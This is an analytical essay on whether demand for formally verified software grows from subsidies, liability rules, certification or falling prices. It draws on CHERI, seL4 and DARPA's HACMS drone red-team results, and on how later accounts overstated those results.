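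Three companies planned to sell CHERI processors in 2025, but none had done so by the time the evaluators finished their work that July. Codasip, which designs processors for others to manufacture, had announced the first commercial CHERI design in 2023, after a customer prompted it and without a grant from the programme. That is some evidence of private demand, although the design was still not on sale two years later. Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Onsemi bought that business in October 2026. The article attributes the modest price to the difficulty of making money from basic processor designs, so the price is weak evidence of CHERI's value.

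The clearest commercial case in 2026 is SCI Semiconductor, a British start-up founded in 2023 to sell microcontrollers based on Microsoft's work. One of its founders announced in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) that the first ICENI chips had come back from the factory in March. By September the company had more than £2m in orders, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the ICENI range. The orders suggest that some buyers want the chip, but they amount to less than 3% of what the government spent on the programme and do not show that buyers will order again.

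The company has also received public money repeatedly. More than £1m in government grants paid for its first team of 20, according to Design & Reuse's *SCI Semiconductor raises £2.5m to develop security-enhanced microcontroller based on CHERI* (2025). The £2.5m it raised came from private investors and the Northern Powerhouse Investment Fund II, which belongs to the state-owned British Business Bank. Managers of the same fund led the £5m round in September 2026, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). Good News For The UK's *Sheffield-based SCI Semiconductor secures £5m to develop new generation of chips* (2026) says the company already has government contracts. Those contracts count as sales only if the departments need the chips for their own equipment.

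Other parts of the CHERI community have also moved from one source of public money to another. Four projects from the original programme won further funding from public bodies, including the defence laboratory DSTL and the National Cyber Security Centre. Several academics told the evaluators that they needed more funding to keep their staff. In May 2025 the government invited bids to run a follow-on programme that would put CHERI into working products. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) lists four projects in defence, energy and national security that were due to start in April 2026, including one on a device that isolates computer displays used for high-security work.

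This pattern fits the critics' view, but it does not show that the money kept buyers away. The obstacles reported to UKRI's evaluators were the cost of new chips, the work of adapting old code, and customers who worry about security but will not pay extra for it. These would have existed without the programme. The follow-on projects are a better test than the original ones, because each is supposed to end with a finished product that a power company or defence contractor could reorder at full price.

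## The view that customers follow obligations or lower prices

The evaluators of the CHERI programme heard about customers who worried about security but would not pay extra for it. On a third view, most buyers are like this, and neither a successful test flight nor an end to research grants would change their behaviour. On this view, they pay for proof when a law, an insurer or a powerful purchaser gives them a reason to, or when the price falls enough to make it worth buying anyway.

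The managers of HACMS partly agreed. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2017 that full proof would probably always cost too much for some sectors, such as online entertainment, unless "regulation, liability considerations, or insurance requirements" made companies do it. They noted that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. They thought verification might become "a very good investment" if the law did so in certain industries.

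Suppose a maker of insulin pumps could spend £3m on a proof that would cut the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 2%, and that an attack would do £50m of harm. The proof would prevent £4m of harm on average, more than it costs. But if the company bore only a tenth of the harm, through lost sales, the proof would save it only £400,000, and it would have no reason to buy. If a court would make the company pay for all the harm, the proof would save it the full £4m. Insurance could have the same effect, but only if insurers charged less for verified pumps.

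### Liability

Insecure software sometimes costs manufacturers money even without a special law. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway, and Fisher and colleagues note that this led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. But a recall comes after someone has found the flaw, and the cheapest response is to fix that one flaw.

The European Union went further in 2024 with a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not business losses. Makers can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Good proof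 tools might weaken that defence for the bugs they rule out, but no court has yet considered this.

The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a law that would make software companies liable but protect those that followed secure practices. No such law had passed by the time the administration left office.

### What certification rewards

Aviation is the best place to look for demand that a rule created, because regulators must approve an aircraft's software before the aircraft can carry passengers. Developers usually seek approval through a standard called DO-178C, which sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. For the most critical software, they must show, among other things, that their tests exercised every decision in the code both ways. In the faulty throttle routine described earlier, the tests with −5, 50 and 2000 would meet this requirement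 but miss the bug. The standard also calls for tests at boundary values, which should catch this bug, but a large program has too many combinations of values to test them all.

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, allows developers to meet some of DO-178C's objectives by formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. They must justify the method and its assumptions, and they still run some tests on the real hardware. The supplement is optional, but it appeals to developers because a proof can replace work they would otherwise have to pay for. Fisher and colleagues likewise said that certification raises development costs dramatically, and that moving some of that effort into verification might improve quality and even save money.

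Airbus had already found this worthwhile. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues reported in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009) that the company had been building formal verification into its avionics development since 2001, under the previous version of the standard. That was more than ten years before HACMS began.

Certification may also explain some of the appeal of CompCert, the verified compiler. Aviation developers often switch off a compiler's optimisations so that inspectors can trace the machine code back to the source more easily. Fisher and colleagues report that programs compiled with CompCert run about twice as fast as those compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, with its optimisations off. An aircraft maker can therefore gain speed as well as assurance. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) names Airbus "and a few other companies"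 as industrial users of CompCert, and says that the company AbsInt supports it. These are real customers, but after 20 years they look more like a protected niche than the start of a wider market.

Cheaper techniques can also help meet the same objectives. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a guide from a company that sells programming tools, lists the objectives that the Ada programming language helps developers meet, such as reviewing source code. A buyer who wants a certificate will compare a proof with other ways of getting certified.

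Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has seven levels of assurance, and the highest requires a formally verified design. It does not require a proof about the code, so seL4's proof goes further than the top level requires but cannot earn a higher rating. Since 2014 the participating governments have generally had to recognise each other's certificates only up to level 2, or up to the requirements of a profile they have agreed for a type of product, which limits the value of higher certificates abroad. Makers of chips for bank cards and passports still pay for higher levels because their customers ask for them. The scheme has therefore created steady demand for high assurance in one industry, but much less demand for proofs of ordinary software.

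### When Britain required proofs

The UK Ministry of Defence once had the kind of rule that the HACMS managers wanted. In 1991 it published Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which required formal methods, including proof, for safety-critical software in defence equipment.

In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), King, Hammond and colleagues described what they believed was the first project completed under the 1991 rule. The software advised a ship's crew on whether a helicopter could operate safely from the deck. The developers wrote about 150 specification-level proofs and dealt with some 9,000 smaller proof obligations in the code. The specification-level proofs found faults much more efficiently than the most efficient phase of testing.

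Even so, the ministry replaced the rule in the mid-2000s with a standard that let contractors choose how to show that their systems were safe. Later standards have kept that freedom. A contractor may offer a proof, but no general British defence rule requires one. For AI, *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, still recommended in 2026 that Britain grow "a trusted supplier and assurance market".

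The code-level proofs used SPARK, a version of Ada designed for verification. AdaCore now sells SPARK tools, and the chipmaker Nvidia adopted them for security-critical software more than ten years after the British rule ended. A beachhead should produce this kind of spread to civilian customers, but Nvidia's adoption is weak evidence that the rule helped, because SPARK already existed in 1991 and many other things happened between the rule and the adoption.

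### American defence policy since HACMS

The US armed services have more buying power than the Ministry of Defence but have been slower to use it. Eight years after the last HACMS flight, *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) described DARPA officials "nudging" military managers to use tools that were going unused. Fisher blamed "learned helplessness", in which officials assume attacks will succeed and then spend billions on repairs.

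DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* urged the services to act quickly but cited no rule that obliged them to. It conceded that formal methods tools were less polished than ordinary ones and needed more expertise and money at the start. Military systems are already required to have a security approval, called an "authority to operate", before anyone may use them. One benefit DARPA listed was that formal methods could automate parts of that approval process.

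The Senate Armed Services Committee pressed for a stronger policy. In its report on the 2026 defence bill, it directed the defence secretary to write a strategy for moving DARPA's research on formal methods into production. This is some evidence that demonstrations do matter, since the senators were responding to work that DARPA had already funded. However, the committee did not require proofs.

That plan was unfinished in May 2026, when the defence official Forrest Shull presented it to an audience of specialists. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, marked the strategy "pre-decisional" and listed among the barriers the "absence of clear guidance that recognizes and incentivizes adoption". The Pentagon therefore had no general requirement for proofs at that point. Shull proposed a series of deliverables that contracts could ask for, each more demanding than the one before:

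| Level | What the contractor would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically |
| 2 | Descriptions of the valid inputs at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety |
| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Full specifications, with proofs of security against a stated threat model |

This would solve a practical problem for purchasers, because a named document is easier to write into a contract than a demand for "formal methods". The effect on the market would depend on which level they required. A rule that required only level 3 could lead to many sales of automatic tools and safer programming languages but create no customers for the kind of proof that seL4 has.

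Contractors may be less hostile to such a rule than expected. According to Shull, all the chief technology officers who attended DARPA's meetings with the defence industry supported stronger standards for resisting cyberattacks. This is plausible because a company that verifies its software voluntarily may lose to a cheaper bid, whereas a common rule would raise every bidder's costs.

Other Pentagon policies have put speed first. Albon (2025) reported in *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo* that the defence secretary directed the department in March 2025 to use a faster route for buying software. Projects on that route must deliver working software at least once a year. Small proofs that run automatically with every change could fit this schedule, but a proof that takes several years would not.

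The Pentagon also loosened a separate rule on contractors' own computer networks. In July, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that contractors would still assess themselves but would not need the planned certificates from outside inspectors. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that officials were still reading the industry's comments in September. This rule never required proofs about software, but its history shows that the government may change a future obligation after a supplier has invested in meeting it.

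A broader instruction from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the defence department, took effect on 8 September 2026. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) makes "verifiable assurance" a condition for operating software. A proof could help to meet that condition, but the instruction also requires operational testers to accept automated test results, security scans and performance data as evidence. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), code written by AI goes through the same reviews and security tests as handwritten code, and humans approve changes to critical functions.

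### Rules for ordinary software

The White House endorsed formal methods for a much wider market in February 2024. *Back to the Building Blocks*, a report from its Office of the National Cyber Director, urged developers to use programming languages that prevent memory errors and recommended formal methods as a further defence, but it had no legal force. The Trump administration took the report off the White House website in January 2025 along with the rest of its predecessor's pages, and in June it cancelled a plan to make federal software suppliers submit evidence of secure development. Government security agencies published new, non-binding advice on memory-safe languages that same month.

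From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will legally require makers of most connected products sold in the EU to assess security risks, supply security updates and keep technical records. Fines can reach €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most makers may assess their own products, but some products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment.

The law is unlikely to create much direct demand for proofs. It forbids selling a product with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, so a company can largely comply by scanning its code and fixing what it finds. It also excludes medical devices, cars and certified aircraft, which have their own rules, and equipment made only for defence. It therefore does not cover insulin pumps and helicopters, the products that the HACMS managers had in mind. The law could create more demand if European standards bodies accept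 proofs as evidence of compliance, particularly for components that many manufacturers share.

### Promising to buy

A government that does not want to regulate can instead make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet makes in quantity, if it meets a set standard. Unlike a research funder, the buyer pays nothing if the attempt fails.

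The best-known example is a vaccine against pneumococcal disease. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5bn to raise the price manufacturers would receive for supplying poor countries. Suitable vaccines were already close to completion, so the commitment mainly encouraged companies to build enough production capacity. Verified software is in a similar position because it works but has few orders.

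A defence ministry could offer £2m for each of ten verified components, such as the software that reads a drone's radio messages. A proof checker would partly determine whether a supplier had succeeded. But the ministry would have to write good specifications in advance. Otherwise, it might have to buy a component that met its specification but was useless, such as a throttle routine that always outputs 0.

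Britain has made such a promise for AI chips. Smyth and Heikkilä (2025) reported in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* that the government had committed £100m to buy chips for running AI models if they met set performance standards, an approach modelled on the purchase of COVID vaccines. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised this to £150m. The same plan offered £18m for research and development in hardware security, including the memory protection that CHERI provides, but made no promise to buy the resulting chips.

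In August 2026 the British government launched a £180m programme for small British AI companies, and it announced the first two winners on 2 December. The programme funds trials, but the government does not promise to order the product if a trial succeeds. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) says the programme makes the government "an early customer". But *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), from Sovereign AI, the government body that runs the programme, calls the work "pre-commercial R&D". Companies develop and test something in a real setting and keep the intellectual property, and most contracts are worth £1m to £3m.

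Judging by the Cabinet Office's description, neither of the first two contracts involves verified software. Arondite will receive £3.1m to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers, and Doubleword will receive £2m to make running AI models cheaper. One of the scheme's four challenges is closer to ARIA's aims. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page invites companies to reduce the risks of AI agents through "architecture, monitoring, and controls". A team could apply with a verified gatekeeper, but also with ordinary monitoring software.

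In October 2026 the UK government announced new money for cyber defence, after a week in which flaws in the PHP programming language had forced government websites across Europe offline. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports £70m for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities and £60m for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to protect critical infrastructure. The shield includes a £25m challenge fund for British companies, which might support a supplier of verified software. As Stan describes them, neither the centre nor the shield includes an order for verified products.

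### What should happen if proof becomes cheap

The other half of the view, still a hypothesis, is that many companies would like proofs but value them at less than they currently cost. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, each with one component worth verifying, two would pay up to £5m for a proof, eight up to £500,000 and the other 90 up to £20,000.

| Price of a proof | Buyers | Total sales |
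|---|---|---|
| £3m | 2 | £6m |
| £300,000 | 10 | £3m |
| £10,000 | 100 | £1m |

In this example, lower prices bring in far more customers but leave suppliers with less revenue. If a law instead fined every company £1m for lacking a proof, all 100 would buy one at £300,000, and sales would reach £30m. Lower prices and obligations can also reinforce each other, since a regulator will find it easier to require something that ordinary companies can afford.

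The hypothesis predicts that if AI or better tools cut the cost of proofs sharply, companies that had refused them will start buying within a few years. Some of these companies should be in industries with no relevant rule, and they should not need to see a government demonstration first. If only regulated industries buy, obligations matter more than price. If hardly anyone buys, companies probably do not want what proofs establish. Dodds describes one such company, a maker of high-assurance systems that cared about compliance tests but not about greater correctness.

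The relevant price is that of the whole job. Even if a proof costs almost nothing, a company may still have to pay engineers to write the specification, change old code and agree on the assumptions.

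## How HACMS built its vehicles and what the attackers found

Arguments about subsidies, rules and prices matter only if verified software keeps attackers out. The HACMS Red Team could not break into the rebuilt vehicles by any route the programme allowed. However, the programme barred some routes, and parts of the software that flew were unverified.

### Two aircraft

The aircraft project had a budget of $18m over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems, or about a sixth of what DARPA spent on HACMS. Rockwell Collins led it, with Galois, Boeing, the University of Minnesota and the seL4 group. A separate team did similar work on a small army robot and a heavy transport truck.

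The researchers' open vehicle was a hobby quadcopter named the SMACCMcopter after the project. Boeing's restricted vehicle was the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. On test flights it carried a safety pilot, who could switch off the autonomous system and take over. Boeing's engineers turned the requirements for a military vehicle, such as obeying only authorised commands, into "challenge problems" for the researchers to solve on the quadcopter.

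In the second of the three 18-month phases, the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter to resemble the Little Bird, because a solution for a toy might not have suited a helicopter. Each aircraft then had a flight computer, which kept it stable and drove the controls, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. At the end of each phase, the Red Team checked that the vehicles still worked and then tried to break into them.

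### Four layers of assurance

A command from the ground passes through several programs before it moves a helicopter's controls, so a proof about one program does not make the aircraft secure. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues built four layers to cover the whole route, which they describe in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018).

The engineers first described the whole system in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), an existing standard for recording a system's processors, its programs and the connections between them. They wrote a contract for each important component, listing the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE then checked whether the contracts together implied a property of the whole system.

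One such property concerned who may steer the helicopter. The Little Bird uses a NATO protocol that gives each ground station one of five levels of control. A station at level 3 may operate the camera, but steering requires level 4 or 5. In simplified form, the contracts were:

1. The authentication component passes on a message only if it comes from an authenticated ground station.
2. The permission component assumes that its messages are authentic, and passes on a steering command only if the station has level 4 or 5.
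3. The input component sends the flight computer only commands that came from the permission component.

The helicopter therefore steers only on a command from an authenticated station with the right level. If the permission component's contract had allowed steering commands from level 3, AGREE would have produced a counterexample, a sequence of events in which a camera operator steers the helicopter.

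AGREE's proofs assume that each program meets its contract. Engineers have to establish this separately, and Cofer and colleagues accept testing as one way to do so. A proof about the whole system can therefore depend partly on tests.

A second tool, Resolute, builds an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. One claim was that the quadcopter executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. For this to hold, the encryption must be sound and every command must pass through the decryption component before reaching the motors. Resolute checks the second condition by tracing the paths through the model. It rebuilds the argument whenever the model changes, so the argument fails if an engineer later adds a path that bypasses decryption.

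**The components.** Galois created a programming language called Ivory for writing the programs. Ivory compiles to C, the usual language for such devices, but leaves out the features of C that cause most memory errors. Arrays have a fixed length, programmers cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses, and every pointer must point to something. The compiler rejects code that breaks these rules, so programmers don't have to write a separate proof of memory safety for each program.

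Memory safety is a much weaker property than correctness. Ivory would accept the faulty throttle routine from earlier, with 1000 typed instead of 100, because it misuses no memory. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) say that without further verification Ivory gives assurance that a program is robust and will not crash, but not that it does the right thing. Much of the new code on the two aircraft therefore had weaker guarantees than seL4, although the team proved a few critical modules fully correct, including one that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area.

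On the mission computers, the seL4 kernel let programs communicate only through the connections in the architecture model. If the model shows no connection between the camera software and the steering software, seL4 must prevent the camera software from sending the steering software anything. It does this by restricting each program to the memory and message channels it has permission to use. A system of this size has tens of thousands of permissions and related objects, too many to set reliably by hand.

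The seL4 group's CAmkES tool generates the detailed settings from a description of the components. It also generates a machine-checked proof that those settings allow the connections in the description and no others. Another program applies the settings at start-up. The group had proved a precise model of that program correct, but had not yet proved the code itself.

The tools checked a model of the aircraft's software, so their results held only if the software matched that model. The University of Minnesota and its partners therefore wrote Trusted Build, which generates the connecting code and the kernel's configuration directly from the AADL model. The team formally verified the code that passes messages between programs on seL4, but relied on inspection and testing for the rest, which was most of Trusted Build. The Red Team had the generator's source code and had found no security hole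 in its output by the time of the project's final technical report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017).

### The cyber-retrofit

Before HACMS, the Little Bird's mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, and Boeing kept part of that software. The HACMS managers compared this to a seismic retrofit, which puts an old building on new foundations and reattaches most of the original structure. Fisher and colleagues call the software version a "cyber-retrofit".

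Klein and colleagues explain it in four steps, using a simplified version of the helicopter:

1. Engineers put all the old software, including Linux, into one virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This adds no security, because the camera software still shares a compartment with everything else.
2. They split the old software between several virtual machines with narrow connections between them. The camera software now has a compartment of its own.
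3. They rewrite the most critical software to run directly on seL4, without Linux. The camera software stays as it was, bugs included.
4. They work out what an attacker could still do. Someone who takes over the camera software can send false data to the mission software, so the mission software has to check whatever it receives.

On the quadcopter, the camera's compartment could send the rest of the system only the position of a box around any object of a chosen colour. The helicopter was harder to protect because in one flight mode it circles whatever point the camera is pointed at. An attacker who controlled the camera might therefore influence where the helicopter went without leaving the compartment, and no proof of isolation would prevent this.

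Boeing's engineers dealt with this by adding a geofence, a rectangle that the helicopter must not leave. The software rejects any uploaded route that would cross the boundary. It also checks the helicopter's position and velocity during flight, and if the helicopter is about to cross, the software makes it circle inside the rectangle. So the retrofit needed a new specification of safe behaviour as well as a better kernel.

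Reusing old software still took work. Boeing replaced the original mission processor because it lacked features that seL4 needed to host virtual machines. Ivory has no equivalent of many C++ features, so the engineers first rewrote the C++ in a simpler style, with fixed-size data structures, and then translated it into Ivory. They avoided changing the ground station's software by placing a small authentication module between it and the radio. The team left the camera software and the data logger largely as old code, partly because it lacked the resources to replace them and partly to give the Red Team somewhere to start.

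According to Cofer and colleagues, engineers from Boeing's defence business and its research arm applied the tools with some support from the researchers. This is some evidence that contractors could learn the skill themselves, as the managers hoped. But specialists were still available to help, and Galois worked with Boeing on the authentication and permission components.

### What the attackers tried

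The programme began with the Red Team attacking the unmodified vehicles for six weeks, with access to their documentation and source code. By February 2013 the team had found serious weaknesses in all of them. It took over the quadcopter in flight and shut out the legitimate operator. Fisher and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the maker of a hobby drone probably cares more about ensuring that someone can always control it than about keeping strangers out.

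The helicopter was a better test. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that it would resist attack. The Red Team broke into it within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory flaws in software from other suppliers. Klein and colleagues report that the attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

Sixteen months into the first phase, the researchers handed over a rebuilt quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They had proved three things about the system as a whole:

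- Its software was memory-safe.
- It would discard any message that was malformed or did not come from an authenticated sender.
- Any valid command that reached it would eventually reach the motor controller.

The Red Team again had six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter, using only wireless attacks, and failed. A DARPA specialist in such attacks called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". It could then do only about 80% of the original's GPS waypoint navigation, so it was not yet a full replacement.

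In the second phase DARPA made the test harder by letting the attackers start inside the aircraft's software. On both aircraft, the camera's compartment ran Linux, and the Red Team received administrator access to it, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. This let them run any code there. After six weeks they had not escaped from the compartment or disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from on board the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera software, but everything the quadcopter needed for flight kept working.

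The helicopter flew with its new mission software in July 2015, 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. The handling mattered to future buyers because a proof is of little use to an air force if the aircraft responds too slowly.

The last phase ended with attacks on both aircraft in flight. On 9 February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with an infected device in a USB socket that maintenance crews used and a camera whose software a supplier had supposedly tampered with. The attack from the USB device tried to spread from the data logger to the rest of the mission software, and the attack from the camera tried to push the helicopter out of its permitted airspace, but both failed.

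In April the team flew the quadcopter twice in Sterling, Virginia, once with unverified software and once with the verified version. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins told Aviation Today that the attackers got in through an unprotected Wi-Fi link (*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). On the first flight they took control and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". On the second they managed only to crash the camera's software compartment, which the operator restarted from the ground within seconds.

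The six-week assessments are better evidence than the flights. In Sterling, the unverified software contained a known hole, and everyone knew which attack was coming. During the assessments, the Red Team could choose its own methods within the programme's rules. The team had earlier succeeded against every unmodified vehicle, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the results.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the assessments. First, Cofer and colleagues describe the Red Team as "friendly adversaries" who reported problems so that the builders could fix them in the next version. That is sensible engineering, but it means the final vehicles had benefited from several rounds of expert attack, which an ordinary customer would have to pay for. Second, the published accounts come from the programme's managers, its builders and DARPA, all of whom had reason to present the results well.

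In August 2021, DARPA let a wider group of attackers try the quadcopter at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Nobody took it over, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Participants could break into the camera software, as the design allowed, but could get no further. The organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, as safety rules required. A few days at a convention probably tested it less severely than six weeks of paid work by professionals, so this result adds only a little to the earlier ones.

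### What the tests and proofs left out

Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team's final report, which found the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" to a degree rarely seen even in systems already in use. In the last phase, the Red Team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed. These results are impressive, but they don't show that the vehicles could resist every attack or that their unverified components were free of such flaws.

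The quoted passage does not list the exceptions, but the programme's rules suggest several. An attacker can always jam a radio link or flood it with messages, so the team could not promise that commands would get through, and could only decide in advance what the aircraft should do when they did not. The team also assumed that authorised users may order anything, including a crash, because a commander might have reason to sacrifice a drone. An attacker who steals an operator's identity therefore gets all of the operator's powers.

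The threat model excluded physical access, but the infected USB device was a partial exception because someone had to plug it in. The test showed that the design could contain one kind of malicious insider, but not that the aircraft would survive someone replacing a circuit board.

Some of the software that flew was also unverified. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because its hardware required it. Boeing rewrote the code for following waypoints and handling inputs and outputs, but kept the old C code for the innermost control loop, which makes the rapid adjustments that keep a helicopter stable. The builders accepted this because everything from outside had to pass through the mission computer first. Their argument is reasonable, but this arrangement protects the flight computer only from attackers. If the old control code had an ordinary bug,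 seL4 on the mission computer would not have stopped it from causing an accident.

Neither aircraft flew a version of seL4 with the full set of proofs, judging by the list Klein and colleagues published in 2018. The seL4 group proves each version for a particular type of processor, and the list showed the complete set for only one type of ARM processor. For the ARM version that can host virtual machines, it included only the proof that the code matches its specification, not the further proofs of isolation. The quadcopter used that version to host Linux, and the helicopter's mission computer used an Intel processor. The versions share much of their code and design, so the proofs still gave good grounds for confidence, but on the helicopter the evidence for isolation came mainly from the Red Team.

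seL4's proofs also don't rule out timing attacks on any processor, in which one program can sometimes learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides on seL4, lists this among the kernel's limitations, along with start-up code that had not yet been verified and a simplified model of the memory hardware.

The team had proofs about the kernel, its configuration and some of the communication code, and joined them with an informal argument. No single theorem showed that the whole aircraft was secure, though Klein and colleagues thought one was feasible with more work. A buyer of the HACMS approach would get strong evidence in several layers, more than testing alone could provide but less than an end-to-end proof.

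### How the story grew

Later accounts were less careful. The Air Force Magazine article on DEF CON called the software "hack-proof" and "unhackable", although it noted that hackers could still get into the camera. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, wrote on the project's mailing list that the kernel had "predictably" and "comprehensively" defeated the hackers.

DARPA published a retelling of the programme when it was urging the armed services to adopt formal methods. It differs from the project's own papers on several points:

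| | DARPA's retelling | Papers from the project |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard during the attack | Two test pilots | One safety pilot mentioned |
| Date | A demonstration in 2016 | Helicopter flights in July 2015 and February 2017 |
| Order of work | Quadcopter first, helicopter afterwards | Work on both from the first phase |
| Remark that the helicopter flew as before | Made after the attack in flight | Made after the July 2015 flight |

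Most of these differences are harmless. The Little Bird has room for two pilots, so a second person may have been aboard. The order is a fair simplification because the researchers usually tried a technique on the quadcopter before Boeing used it, although seL4 was already running on the helicopter's hardware in March 2014. The last difference matters more. According to Fisher and colleagues, the in-flight attack during the second phase was on the unoccupied quadcopter, and the attack on the helicopter came in 2017. DARPA appears to have merged the two helicopter flights into one more exciting event.

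DARPA also wrote that the team was so confident that it was willing to risk the pilots' lives. The risk was real but smaller than this suggests because, as Rockwell Collins explained, the safety pilot could override the autonomous system and keep the flight safe whatever the engineers had changed. The team had also built a verified component to determine whether the helicopter was on the ground, since an error could make the aircraft roll over or lose control. It showed this component only in a simulator, because demonstrating an attack on the old version near the ground seemed too dangerous even with a pilot aboard.

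Two of DARPA's stronger claims also need qualifying. It wrote that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera's compartment, but the proofs did not fully cover the version of seL4 on the helicopter. It also wrote that nobody has hacked the system "to this day". No published test contradicts this, but the Little Bird belongs to Boeing and few outsiders have had a chance to attack it. The seL4 group's claims about real products would be more convincing if outsiders had been attacking those products for years.

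Exaggeration can hurt sales. A customer who buys "unhackable" software and is then attacked through a stolen password may conclude that proofs do not work, even though no proof covered passwords. "Resilient against most forms of attack" is a less exciting claim, but a supplier could put it in a contract.

### Valid commands that cause harm

The assumption that authorised users may order anything has drawn the most direct technical criticism. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, point out that an attacker who controls the ground station, such as a disgruntled employee, can do damage with well-formed, properly authenticated commands. A system built like the SMACCMcopter would accept such a command as valid and carry it out.

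They give three examples from MAVLink, a widely used protocol for controlling drones. An operator can order a drone to open its parachute while it is still climbing. An operator can also change several flight settings to values that are each within the permitted range but together make the drone unstable. A drone that receives more waypoints than expected may keep the extra ones and follow them on a later mission.

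These are failures of specification. In the third contract of the helicopter example, the input component guarantees only where a command came from, not whether it is safe to follow, so a proof of the contract would succeed even if the command made the drone crash.

Amorim and colleagues propose keeping the HACMS design and adding a monitor that checks each command against rules about the state of the drone. The rules for the parachute require, among other things, that the drone is high enough and not gaining altitude. seL4 prevents an attacker who has taken over the drone's network software from sending commands that bypass the monitor. The monitor detected all three kinds of attack.

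The evaluation ran entirely in simulation, with two popular autopilots. Isolation and monitoring together raised the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds on one autopilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds on the other. Most of this increase came from isolation. A drone company would probably worry more about memory use, which more than doubled on the first autopilot, from about 39 to 85 megabytes. Amorim and colleagues think the drones are still easy to control and that better engineering would reduce the delay.

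The HACMS builders had partly addressed this problem. The Little Bird's geofence rejected routes that crossed the boundary, even when an authorised station had sent them. But someone has to decide which commands each further rule should block, and the right answer is not always obvious. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who opens the parachute against the rules to slow the drone down and avoid a head-on crash, which a rule written to stop the disgruntled employee would also prevent.

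## Who in government kept paying after HACMS

Parts of the US government kept paying for HACMS technology after 2017, but most of the traceable money came from DARPA and went to more research. The US military had seemed the most likely first customer because it operated its own drones, helicopters and trucks, and DARPA belonged to the same department.

In press releases, a "transition" can mean a research contract, a trial on a military vehicle or an order for equipment in service, and only the last of these is clearly a sale.

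### Robots, trucks and satellites

In the transition studies at the end of HACMS, researchers worked with military programmes on systems ranging from ground robots to satellites. Fisher and colleagues report that HACMS developers often built the proofs of concept with experts on the system, which gave some future users practice with the tools. In its later accounts of HACMS, DARPA names no system in service that came out of these studies.

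The clearest evidence of continued government funding comes from the Army's vehicles. The research company HRL led the HACMS team that worked on Army ground vehicles. According to Trustworthy Systems, the team designed its tools so that non-experts could combine high-assurance components with ordinary ones.

The Army then paid a company outside the HACMS ground team for self-driving convoy trucks. Robotic Research won a three-year contract worth $49.7m in 2018, according to I-Connect007's *Robotic Research Demonstrates Reverse-Capable Platooning for US Army Ground Autonomy Program*. That was nearly three times the budget of the HACMS aircraft project.

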